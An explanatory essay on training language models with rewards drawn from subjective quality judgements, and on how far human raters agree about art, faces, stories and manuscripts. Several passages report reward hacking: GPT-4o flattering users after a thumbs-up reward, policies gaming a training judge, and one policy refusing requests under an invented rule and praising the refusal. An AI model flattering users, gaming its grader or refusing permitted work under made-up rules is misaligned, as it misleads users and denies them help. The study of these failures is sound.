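# Reward signals for subjective quality and the drift of self-improvement loops

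## How a judgement of quality becomes a training signal

Developers of language and image models increasingly train them on judgements of quality, such as which of two poems reads better, which reply sounds friendlier, or which picture is more pleasing to look at. Some of these judgements come from people and the rest from other models. Training converts them into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher. The reward can favour traits that nobody intended it to. In late 2025, for example, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward for playful, nerdy style.

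### From poem to reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better poems. The model being trained is called the *policy*. *Definitions & Background*, part of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, defines the policy as a probability distribution π(y|x). Given a prompt x, such as a request for a poem about a harbour in winter, the policy assigns a probability to every possible completion y.

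Before any judge evaluates its output, the policy goes through *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects prompts with finished answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the answers used for ChatGPT as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". This trains the policy to imitate the answers, but gives it no information about which of its own poems is better.

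*Reinforcement learning* adds that information. The policy writes several versions of the harbour poem, a judge scores each one, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring versions more likely and low-scoring versions less likely. The judge may be a *reward model*, a network that developers train on human or machine preferences to score any output. It may also be an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, with or without writing out its reasoning first. An LLM judge often works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For the harbour poem, the criteria might include a steady metre and an ending that does not restate the opening.

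Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this procedure on general user requests, with eight outputs per prompt and an LLM judge that scored each from 0 to 9. Their algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the absolute level of the scores has no effect. If four poems score 4, 5, 5 and 8, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The poems then receive −1.0, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, and only the last becomes more probable.

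The division can also amplify a judge's small biases. If four harbour poems are equally good but one mentions the moon, a judge with a slight bias towards moons might score them 6, 6, 6 and 6.5. After normalization, the moon poem receives +1.73, a stronger push than the poem above got for being three points better than its nearest rival. A bias too small to notice in any single grade can therefore steer training if it is present every time.

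In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) applied a version of this process to poetry, training models of up to seven billion weights on expert poems. They dropped the normalization just described. The same network served as both the policy, which wrote poems, and the critic. The critic saw an expert's poem beside one of the policy's and had to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earned its reward when the critic picked wrongly. The seven-billion-weight model's win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than those of rival methods that also did without a verifier. GPT-5 chose the winners, so the result measures success with another machine judge and does not show how human readers would have voted.

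### Reward minus a penalty

The standard formula for this kind of training gives the policy two things to balance. It should choose π so as to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the expected reward, the average score r over many prompts for completions that the policy writes. The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning, usually just after supervised fine-tuning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. To estimate it, the trainer samples poems from the policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The result is zero when the two models are identical. A poem that is a hundred times more probable under the policy than under the reference contributes log 100, or about 4.6. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

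Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each poem keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Consider two poems that were equally likely at the start, one of them a single point ahead. With β at 10, the better-scored poem ends up 1.1 times as probable as the other. With β at 1 the ratio is 2.7, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. The same one-point preference can be a nudge or a near-total takeover, depending on a number that has nothing to do with poetry.

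The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the judge's scores favour better poems or just more mentions of the moon, so it doesn't measure quality either.

Lambert notes that the first researchers to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target divergence and adjusted β to keep the policy near it. Later recipes settled on a small constant, and several prominent ones from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. Lambert attributes this partly to the use of mechanical checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, because rewards from these are much harder to over-optimize than rewards from a learned model. That reason does not apply to poems, but it is doubtful that the penalty would prevent over-optimization there either. Liu and colleagues trained without it by default, and when they added it, their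 policies still learned to score well with the training judge while their scores from a stronger judge fell.

### Why nobody can check a poem

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Experts had to judge whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but checking the proof of that statement required no human judgement.

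No such procedure exists for the harbour poem, and competent readers routinely disagree about poems and stories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on how much judges agree, measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the craft of 48 stories, kappa was .39 for structure and .27 for coherence. For manuscript reviewers, it averaged .17 across 48 studies.

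Poets seem to have done better. When ten of them rated the creativity of 205 poems, their average rating had a reliability of .83. By the usual formula for pooled ratings, that corresponds to a correlation of only about .33 between any two of the poets. Quality is "subjective" in the sense that individual verdicts differ and no test can settle the difference, but the verdicts are far from random, and an average over enough judges can be quite stable.

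A developer who trains a model on judgements of quality must decide whose judgements to use. The *target quality* of a poem is how the chosen readers would judge it on reflection. The *proxy score* is the score the judge gives it. Training uses the proxy score because reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of scores, and readers are slow and expensive.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much improvement can be lost when a weaker judge replaces an expert. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write thousand-word stories, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert and marked the stories out of 100. Training directly on the expert's marks raised them by 39 points. When the small model served as its own judge, with the same grading instructions, training raised the expert's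 marks by only about three points, or 8% of that gain, before they began to fall. Because the "expert" was itself a model, the experiment compares a weak judge with a strong one and doesn't show how closely the strong judge agrees with human readers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they agree closely, since it found that off-the-shelf judges, and even model-generated rubrics, gave expert human writing too little credit compared with fluent machine prose.

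### Three loops

Writing, judging and improving can repeat, and it matters a great deal where the repetition takes place.

Within one conversation, a model can draft the harbour poem, criticize the draft and revise it as many times as the user wants. This *self-critique loop* doesn't change the model's weights. Only the text carries over from one round to the next, so any problems that develop in it disappear when the user starts a new conversation.

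A *training loop* changes the weights. The judged outputs of one round become the training data or the rewards for the next, so a habit picked up in the harbour poem may turn up in an answer about tax law. A *fixed judge* applies the same standard throughout, while an *updated judge* learns from new outputs or new ratings during training. In one of Ye and Benton's procedures, the policy trains for 50 steps, the expert marks about a hundred fresh stories, and training continues unless the marks have dropped significantly. If they have, the expert grades new work and the researchers use the expert's comments to rewrite the judge's rubric. Four rounds of this recovered up to 35% of the possible gain, most of it by the end of the first revision. Cai and colleagues go further and train their critic continuously alongside the policy.

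The slowest loop runs from one model generation to the next. A company keeps outputs of its current model and uses some of them to train the next one, or trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Because habits pass through the dataset, a new model can inherit one even after the company has withdrawn the reward that produced it. The goblins got into the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5 this way. A user can end a conversation and a laboratory can return to an earlier checkpoint, but to stop a habit from passing between generations, someone has to know what to look for in the data.

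### Three failures

*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy score rises while target quality stagnates or falls. A public case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After release it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, had together caused the problem. Users had approved of individual answers that reflected behaviour they would not have chosen on reflection. The failure appeared in a single update, without building up over repeated rounds. It also did not depend on answers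 becoming more alike, because flattery can differ from user to user.

*Homogenization* means that outputs become more alike, within one model or across models, whether or not each is good. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. Any one of these may be a good metaphor. The researchers only sampled from finished models, so the test involved neither a judge's score nor a series of rounds.

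However, the example makes the case for homogenization look stronger than it is. It comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which described the answers as falling into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant image and a long tail of others, both in their own data and in answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen a river. The river metaphor does seem to arise without any reward. In the sample answers in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), versions of the open models OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 already give it after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

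*Drift* is an unrequested change in style or content that accumulates over repeated rounds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) isolates it by repeatedly asking a model to edit a document and then reverse the edit. A perfect editor would return the original each time, but the models' documents degraded, and access to tools did not help. This was not reward hacking, because no score was involved, and documents damaged this way need not become more alike. The method cannot show how far a text's style has drifted, because a request to improve style has no unique inverse.

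*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies changes in style along a chain of models, each of which writes its own version of the text it receives and passes that on. The researchers track toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases that are negligible in one output can add up along the chain and move the text towards an attractor, the researchers' term for a state that chains tend to approach. If chains with different starting texts approach the same attractor, their texts have become more alike as well as drifted.

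The failures can also occur together in training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one policy scored close to the maximum with outputs that refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it and then praised the refusal. The researchers read 100 of its outputs by hand and found the same pattern in all of them.

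## How far people agree about what is beautiful or well made

Any two of the ten poets described above agreed only loosely, yet the average of all ten was stable. A developer who wants to use such an average as a training target needs to know why the poets disagreed. One poet may have different tastes from the others, mark more strictly, or give the same poem a different score a week later. Psychologists have worked out how to separate these causes, mostly by studying ratings of pictures and faces, but the evidence for writing is rougher.

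### The parts of a rating

Suppose Anna and Ben give two poems marks out of seven. Anna gives the harbour poem 6 and a sonnet 4, while Ben gives them 3 and 5. Ben's scores are a point lower on average, which may mean only that he marks more strictly. Both poems average 4.5, so the two readers have no shared preference. The remaining difference is that Anna prefers the harbour poem by two points and Ben prefers the sonnet by two. If both give the same scores next week, they have different tastes, but if Anna swaps her two scores, at least part of the difference was chance.

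With many raters and many objects, the same reasoning becomes a *variance decomposition*. In its simplest form, the rating that judge j gives to object i on occasion t is

y_ijt = μ + S_i + J_j + (J×S)_ij + e_ijt

Here μ is the overall mean, S_i is how far raters in general place the object above or below that mean, and J_j is the judge's generosity. The interaction (J×S)_ij is this judge's extra liking or dislike for this object. The error e_ijt is whatever changes between occasions. The variance of S measures *shared taste*, and the variance of the interaction measures *private taste*.

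One round of ratings yields a single score for each pairing of judge and object. That score includes the sum of the judge's private taste for the object (the interaction) and error, which no calculation can separate. Each person therefore has to rate everything twice, because private taste carries over to the second round and error doesn't.

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp condensed the result into a *beholder index*:

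bi₁ = V(J×S) / [ V(J×S) + V(S) ]

where V stands for variance. The index is 0 if all the stable differences in how people rate the objects are common to everyone, and 1 if they are all private. Error does not enter it, and neither does the judge's generosity. That last omission is debatable. A person who gives every painting a low score may use the scale differently, or may really enjoy paintings less. On the second reading, V(J) belongs with private taste, and Hönekopp's alternative index, bi₂, adds it above and below the line. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how artworks affect viewers, takes no strong position on which index is better. For ranking objects the question hardly matters, since a constant shift leaves each person's order intact.

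### Paintings, faces and landscapes

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to 95 young women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale. The women first viewed the whole series at two seconds a picture, to get a sense of its range, then saw each picture again for five seconds and rated it. They repeated the whole procedure a week later.

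The researchers deliberately chose paintings that varied in appeal. If the paintings had all been about equally likeable, the raters would have had little to agree about, and the study would have overestimated the role of private taste. Any figure of this kind depends on the objects being rated as well as the people rating them.

About half the women, assigned at random, rated by their own taste. Their ratings varied for these reasons:

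| Source of variance | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater × picture (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater (use of the scale, or general liking) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session and its interactions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The beholder index was 0.74 for the abstract paintings, which means private taste outweighed shared taste by almost three to one. For faces it was 0.36, so shared taste was the larger part. The alternative index was 0.79 for the paintings and 0.44 for the faces. Leder and colleagues gave no significance test because they knew of no adequate one for these indices, but their result for faces nearly matches Hönekopp's earlier 0.37 for women judging men. The raters knew little about art and the paintings were unfamiliar to them, so the figures may not hold for experts or for famous works.

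The other women had to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. Raters whom a company pays to judge for its users have much the same task. The women did this well for faces, where the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 and the index fell to 0.27. For paintings, the averages correlated at only 0.64 and the index fell to 0.68. Shared taste rose by just two percentage points, while error rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. The women seem to have replaced some of their own taste with guesswork. They also assumed that other people were easier to please, and their scores averaged 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than those of the women who rated for themselves.

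*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to landscapes and buildings. Participants rated how pleasing each image was and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In both tasks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reports agreement between observers of 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. Each person's own ratings were about equally consistent in every category, so careless rating does not explain the low agreement on art.

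Vessel tentatively suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of them have consequences in daily life. Chamberlain cautions that people may share a preference because they have seen the same things, not because of anything in the object. Some shared preferences do follow measurable features, however. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser, 2026), 37 people rated the beauty of a nature documentary moment by moment, and 30 others did the same for an animated film in the style of van Gogh. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the frames, including colour, symmetry and motion, partly predicted the ratings of a viewer whose data it had not used. Models fitted to one film also predicted ratings of the other.

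### Reliable averages from divided raters

Researchers often report agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1. For the abstract paintings in Leder's study alpha was 0.92, a figure that most readers would take as near-unanimity. Yet the ratings of two women picked at random correlated at only about 0.2. Both numbers are correct. Alpha estimates how closely the average of this panel would match the average of another panel of the same size, and averages become more stable as a panel grows. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relation for k raters whose ratings correlate at r on average:

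α = k·r / [ 1 + (k − 1)·r ]

For the paintings, the 95 women formed two groups of about 47, so α = 47 × 0.2 / (1 + 46 × 0.2) = 9.4 / 10.2 = 0.92. Even if nobody's taste changed, a group of five such women would give an α of 0.56, and a group of 200 would give 0.98.

Ratings averaged over many people can be reliable even when individuals agree very little. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, tested an extreme case by asking people how much strangers' faces resembled their own mother or father. Raters with different parents have no reason to agree, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.08, yet ten raters still produced an alpha of 0.48. Kramer and colleagues point out that at a correlation of 0.10, 80 raters would produce an alpha of 0.90. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar gap for everyday images.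 The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but individuals correlated with one another at only about 0.40.

Comparing how well raters agree with each other and with themselves is more informative. In Kramer's study, two people's ratings of how masculine or feminine strangers looked correlated at 0.79, and each person's first and second ratings at 0.87, so personal taste could explain little of the variation. For dominance the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. The second round followed the first after only a short break, so memory may have made people look somewhat more consistent than they were.

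### How well one prediction can fit one person

Suppose a model knew the average taste of Leder's raters perfectly. How closely would its scores follow the ratings of a single viewer? The variance components give the answer. Her generosity drops out, because it raises or lowers all her ratings equally, and the highest possible correlation with her ratings from one session is

√( V(S) / [ V(S) + V(J×S) + V(session×S) + V(e) ] )

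This calculation gives √(0.460 / 2.461) = 0.43 for the paintings and √(1.179 / 2.338) = 0.71 for the faces. More data about average taste could not raise either number.

Noise in this viewer's ratings explains only part of the shortfall. A model that knew her stable taste, both shared and private, could reach a correlation of √(1.802 / 2.461) = 0.86 with her ratings of the paintings, twice what a model of average taste reaches. For the faces it could reach 0.89, a much smaller gain over the average-taste model's 0.71. If she rated the paintings repeatedly until her errors averaged out, the model of average taste would still correlate with her ratings at only 0.51. Cleaner ratings of the paintings would therefore help much less than learning her private taste.

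These ceilings apply to one person's ratings. The same average-taste model would predict the *average* of a large panel almost perfectly, so a developer who tests it only against averages would not see that it predicts individuals less well.

### Grammar, clarity and stories

Studies of writing usually report how much readers agree without having each reader rate the same piece more than once, so they can't separate personal taste from rating error. They still show that agreement depends heavily on what readers are asked to judge.

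Readers tend to agree more when they can check the text against something. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), English teachers graded stories on four qualities. For relevance, they checked whether the story followed its prompt. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.38 to 0.41, where 1 means two teachers rank the stories identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. For likability, it was 0.09 to 0.12, though the teachers tried to be objective and some said they set personal preference aside. They could disagree even about grammar, since one teacher did not count punctuation as part of it.

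In *Narrative-UFET* (2026), two annotators rated each set of stories. They agreed well about grammar, scoring 0.80 and 0.84 on the two sets, where 1 is perfect agreement. For creativity, agreement was 0.74 on one set and 0.45 on the other. However, most ratings were in the upper part of the rating scale, and the researchers used Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that stays high in such cases. The annotators may have agreed mainly that the stories contained few mistakes, and might still have ranked them differently.

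Agreement about clarity falls in between. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* cites a published figure of 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, for three experts who graded simplified German texts. For the readability of scientific summaries, kappa was about 0.6 after the grades were reduced to two. Judgements of how well a text explains something vary more. When single raters scored teaching materials against a rubric, agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 depending on the item. For averages over ten raters, the range was 0.60 to 0.92, again because of the Spearman–Brown effect.

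People agree even less about the literary quality of stories. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites reliability figures from Chhun and colleagues (2022) for the average of three annotators' ratings: .28 for surprise, .29 for coherence, .46 for engagement and .56 for complexity, with a mean of .40 over six criteria. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that mean corresponds to about .18 for a single reader, close to the 0.2 for abstract paintings. In *CLIN* (2026), the average of five annotators' ratings of short Persian literary texts had a reliability of .395 for originality and .557 for elaboration, or roughly .12 and .20 for one annotator. These measures count differences in strictness as disagreement, so they are slightly lower than a correlation would be.

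Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Relationships among creativity indices* (Ishiguro, Sato and colleagues, 2022), 88 Japanese undergraduates wrote haiku and made pictures from cut paper, and five specialists in each art judged the results. The reliability of the judges' averaged ratings, which reflects how far they agreed, was .75 for the pictures but below .20 for the haiku, and the researchers dropped the haiku ratings from their analysis. The same students made both, with half an hour for each task, so haste and inexperience cannot fully explain the difference.

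People often agree more about whether a feature is present than about how good it is. Trained coders who marked absurd humour in television scenes reached agreement of .82, whereas three comedians rating the originality of 240 jokes reached only .19. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* includes both figures in its collection. It matches published figures for human agreement to 679 criteria that language models can already convey to one another, or may learn to, and classes agreement as high for 4%, moderate for 43% and low for 53%. These percentages are rough, because the study of 48 stories cited earlier accounts for 131 of the 357 low verdicts, and most of the studies had people rate a whole story, joke or manuscript, not the specific criterion.

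Averages over many texts can show a clear difference in quality between authors even when readers disagree about individual stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, three annotators who did not know who had written the stories placed human authors above the language models, and the order of the authors was the same on all four criteria.

### Manuscripts under review

Peer review provides the largest record of experts judging whether long, complicated texts are well made. The average kappa of .17 given earlier for manuscript reviewers comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which drew on studies of 19,443 manuscripts. It also found a mean intraclass correlation of .34 between reviewers. Reviewers can agree more about presentation than about technical questions. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, they agreed at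 least partly on a manuscript's flow and structure 72% of the time, but on its statistics only 52%. Neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits the variance of the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers shared (1.28), a part due to each reviewer's general strictness (0.24) and a remainder (1.27). Once the scores are corrected for strictness, about half of their variation is specific to individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but each reviewer scored a paper only once, so that half mixes lasting opinion with error.

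Reviewers may share even less than half of the variation in their scores. If they shared half, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The observed correlation was 0.55, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between single reviewers, close to the figure for journals. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper, so their scores come to agree for reasons other than its quality.

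*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat of the experiment. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about the top papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. This makes such judgements awkward to train a model on, because training pushes outputs towards the top of the scale.

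Agreement can also fall when reviewers stay the same but the work they judge becomes more similar in quality. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that two first-round readings of a paper at another large conference, ICLR, correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027. Up to 2025, the spread of scores for a single paper had narrowed slightly, but the estimated variance between papers had fallen by a third, since fewer papers earned clearly high ratings and more gathered near the acceptance line. Leder's team had chosen an uneven set of paintings to avoid this effect. The same effect is likely when a developer asks raters to choose among drafts of nearly equal quality.

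Some of the seemingly random disagreement among reviewers is stable. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 signed ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. In a simple model, differences in the experts' strictness explained 26% of the variance and the papers explained 18%. The researchers then let the model weight qualities such as novelty or technical advance differently for each expert. In this model, the experts accounted for 61% of the variance, mostly through their personal weightings, and papers and journals together accounted for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the papers, the share due to personal weightings fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility did not explain the original result.

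The 61% is hard to interpret, though. Experts chose which papers to recommend, so weak ones were largely missing, and most papers had only one rating. The experts also supplied the descriptions themselves, so a personal weighting may partly reflect how someone uses a label such as "technical advance" rather than how much they value technical advances.

### Treating noise and taste differently

If Anna's second score for the harbour poem differs from her first, averaging the two gives a better estimate of her opinion. Clearer instructions or more time may also help. If Anna and Ben each give the same scores again, a third reading by either adds almost nothing. More readers improve the estimate of average taste, but that doesn't bring Anna's or Ben's taste any closer to it. The average may still be the right target for a poem on a public monument, but using it for a poem that Anna has asked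 for discards much of what she wanted.

Pooled scores hide private taste, so a developer who wants to preserve it has to record who gave each rating. They also hide differences between groups, such as experts and ordinary readers, who may prefer different things. Differences in strictness are easier to handle, because subtracting each rater's mean score removes them if everyone has rated a comparable set of items. Having raters score even a sample of the items twice would show how much of the remaining disagreement is worth modelling, and how far a rater's inconsistency limits the accuracy of any reward model trained on that person's choices.

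Persuading raters to agree is riskier. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving the reviewers any new information. The correlation still rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can correct mistakes, but we can't tell from the public scores how often they do. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, discussion barely changed the correlation between the average scores of two committees reviewing the same papers, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

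Cortes and Lawrence warn that judges can agree perfectly and still judge badly, as two committees would if they both accepted papers according to how many references they contain. They argue that where errors are unavoidable, some variation between judges can be useful because it keeps the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

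## What experts and ordinary readers prefer

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) also had 106 college students rate the 205 poems described earlier. The students' average ratings correlated with the ten poets' at only 0.22. A model trained to please the poets would learn to write differently from one trained to please the students, so a developer has to decide whose judgement the reward should copy, and the traditional choice is the experts'.

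### Hume's true judges

The philosopher David Hume gave the best-known defence of that answer in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains, he regarded beauty mainly as a pleasure of the imagination. Even so, he thought some people are better equipped than others to respond to a work because they have good sense and a delicate feeling for detail, have practised judging works of that kind, have compared many of them, and have put aside their prejudices. The joint verdict of these "true judges" is his standard of taste.

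Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One likes it apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key proves that both men had tasted something real. Critics of a poem usually have no such proof, which leaves Hume open to an objection.

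The objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle, because he says good art is what true judges approve of and true judges are the people who can recognize good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way to identify good art that doesn't depend on the judges' verdict. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* distinguishes two standards in Hume's essay, the general rules of art and the judges' joint verdict. Hume points to works that have pleased people in different countries for centuries, such as Homer's. If a critic sees nothing in any of them, we have some reason to doubt that critic.

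The test of time is less help with a new poem. A developer could still look for critics with Hume's five qualities. Practice and comparison are fairly easy to check, for example by asking how many sonnets a person has read. Delicacy requires a test like the one in Hume's story of the key in the cask. Freedom from prejudice is the hardest to check, because the training that gives a critic practice may also have instilled prejudice.

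### Agreement as a measure of creativity

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, a procedure for judging creativity by expert agreement. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* (Mutter and Hübner, 2024) quotes her definition, under which a product is creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is. Appropriate observers are people who know the field.

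*A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes how to have judges rate creativity. The researcher chooses an open-ended task, such as making a collage, and recruits judges with experience in the field. The judges work alone, see the products in random order, and rate them against one another rather than against a fixed standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they distinguish "creative" from "well made".

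The judges in Amabile's technique receive no rubric and no training. Kaufman and Baer (2012) explain in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that if psychologists told poets what to look for, the scores would reflect the psychologists' idea of a good poem. An LLM judge that works from a developer's rubric raises the same problem. Researchers often call Amabile's technique a "gold standard", and Cseh and Jeffries examine that status critically in *A scattered CAT*. The technique has also become a source of training data. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* uses human ratings to build automatic scorers.

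The technique leaves Hume's circle in place. Kaufman and Baer argue that the experts in a field collectively define what is creative in it, and that their opinion should prevail when novices disagree. They point out that prize committees work this way. But if experts are right by definition, experiments can't test whether they are right, only how well other people's ratings would substitute for theirs.

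Kaufman and Baer bring together many such comparisons, including these:

| Works | Other raters | Correlation with experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 205 short poems by college students | 106 college students | 0.22 |
| Short stories by college students | 106 college students | 0.71 |
| 680 films | 129 college students | 0.43 |
| Films | Users of film websites | 0.72 |
| 28 poems | Gifted young writers | 0.78 |
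| 27 short stories | Gifted young writers | 0.77 |
| Collages by children | Psychologists | 0.44 |

Chance cannot explain the low correlation for the 205 poems. The poets' average had a reliability of 0.83 and the students' 0.94, so the two averages could have correlated at up to √(0.83 × 0.94) = 0.88. An average of any ten students would have a reliability of only 0.58, and it would take about 36 students to match the reliability of the ten poets. Even then, the students' average would measure something different from the poets' view, and adding more students would not bring it much closer.

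The poems were an unusual test because they were science fiction haiku, a form in which few poets specialize, and were written in ten minutes. Even specialists can disagree about a short form, as the five haiku judges in Ishiguro's study did. For stories, the gap between experts and novices is much smaller. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, built an automatic measure of how far apart a story's words are in meaning. The measure predicted experts' and nonexperts' creativity ratings equally well, so both groups seem to respond to some of the same things.

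People with some experience generally come closer to the experts than novices do, but it isn't always clear who the experts are. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and Baer describe, three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings. Music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Two groups of children, aged about seven and twelve, also agreed with each other, but not with the adults. A developer who picked the composers as the most accomplished judges would have had no usable standard.

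### Human and AI prose

Two papers show how much the choice of readers can matter when human and AI writing are compared. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) draw on the same writing contest. Nearly all of the 28 human contestants came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs). They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and George Saunders. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages from each author. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete books.

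The 28 writers then served as expert judges. They saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the better-written one. Nobody judged their own work. The two papers report the same expert panel and levels of expert agreement but use different lay panels. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 131 lay readers and counted the majority vote on each pair. The other paper used 516 general readers, all with college degrees, and analysed every individual choice.

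| | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuned AI: pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Prompted AI: agreement between readers (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI: agreement between readers (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI passage came from a prompted model, but they preferred the AI passage when it came from a fine-tuned model. The majority figures for lay readers come from the panel of 131, and the kappas come from the panel of 516.

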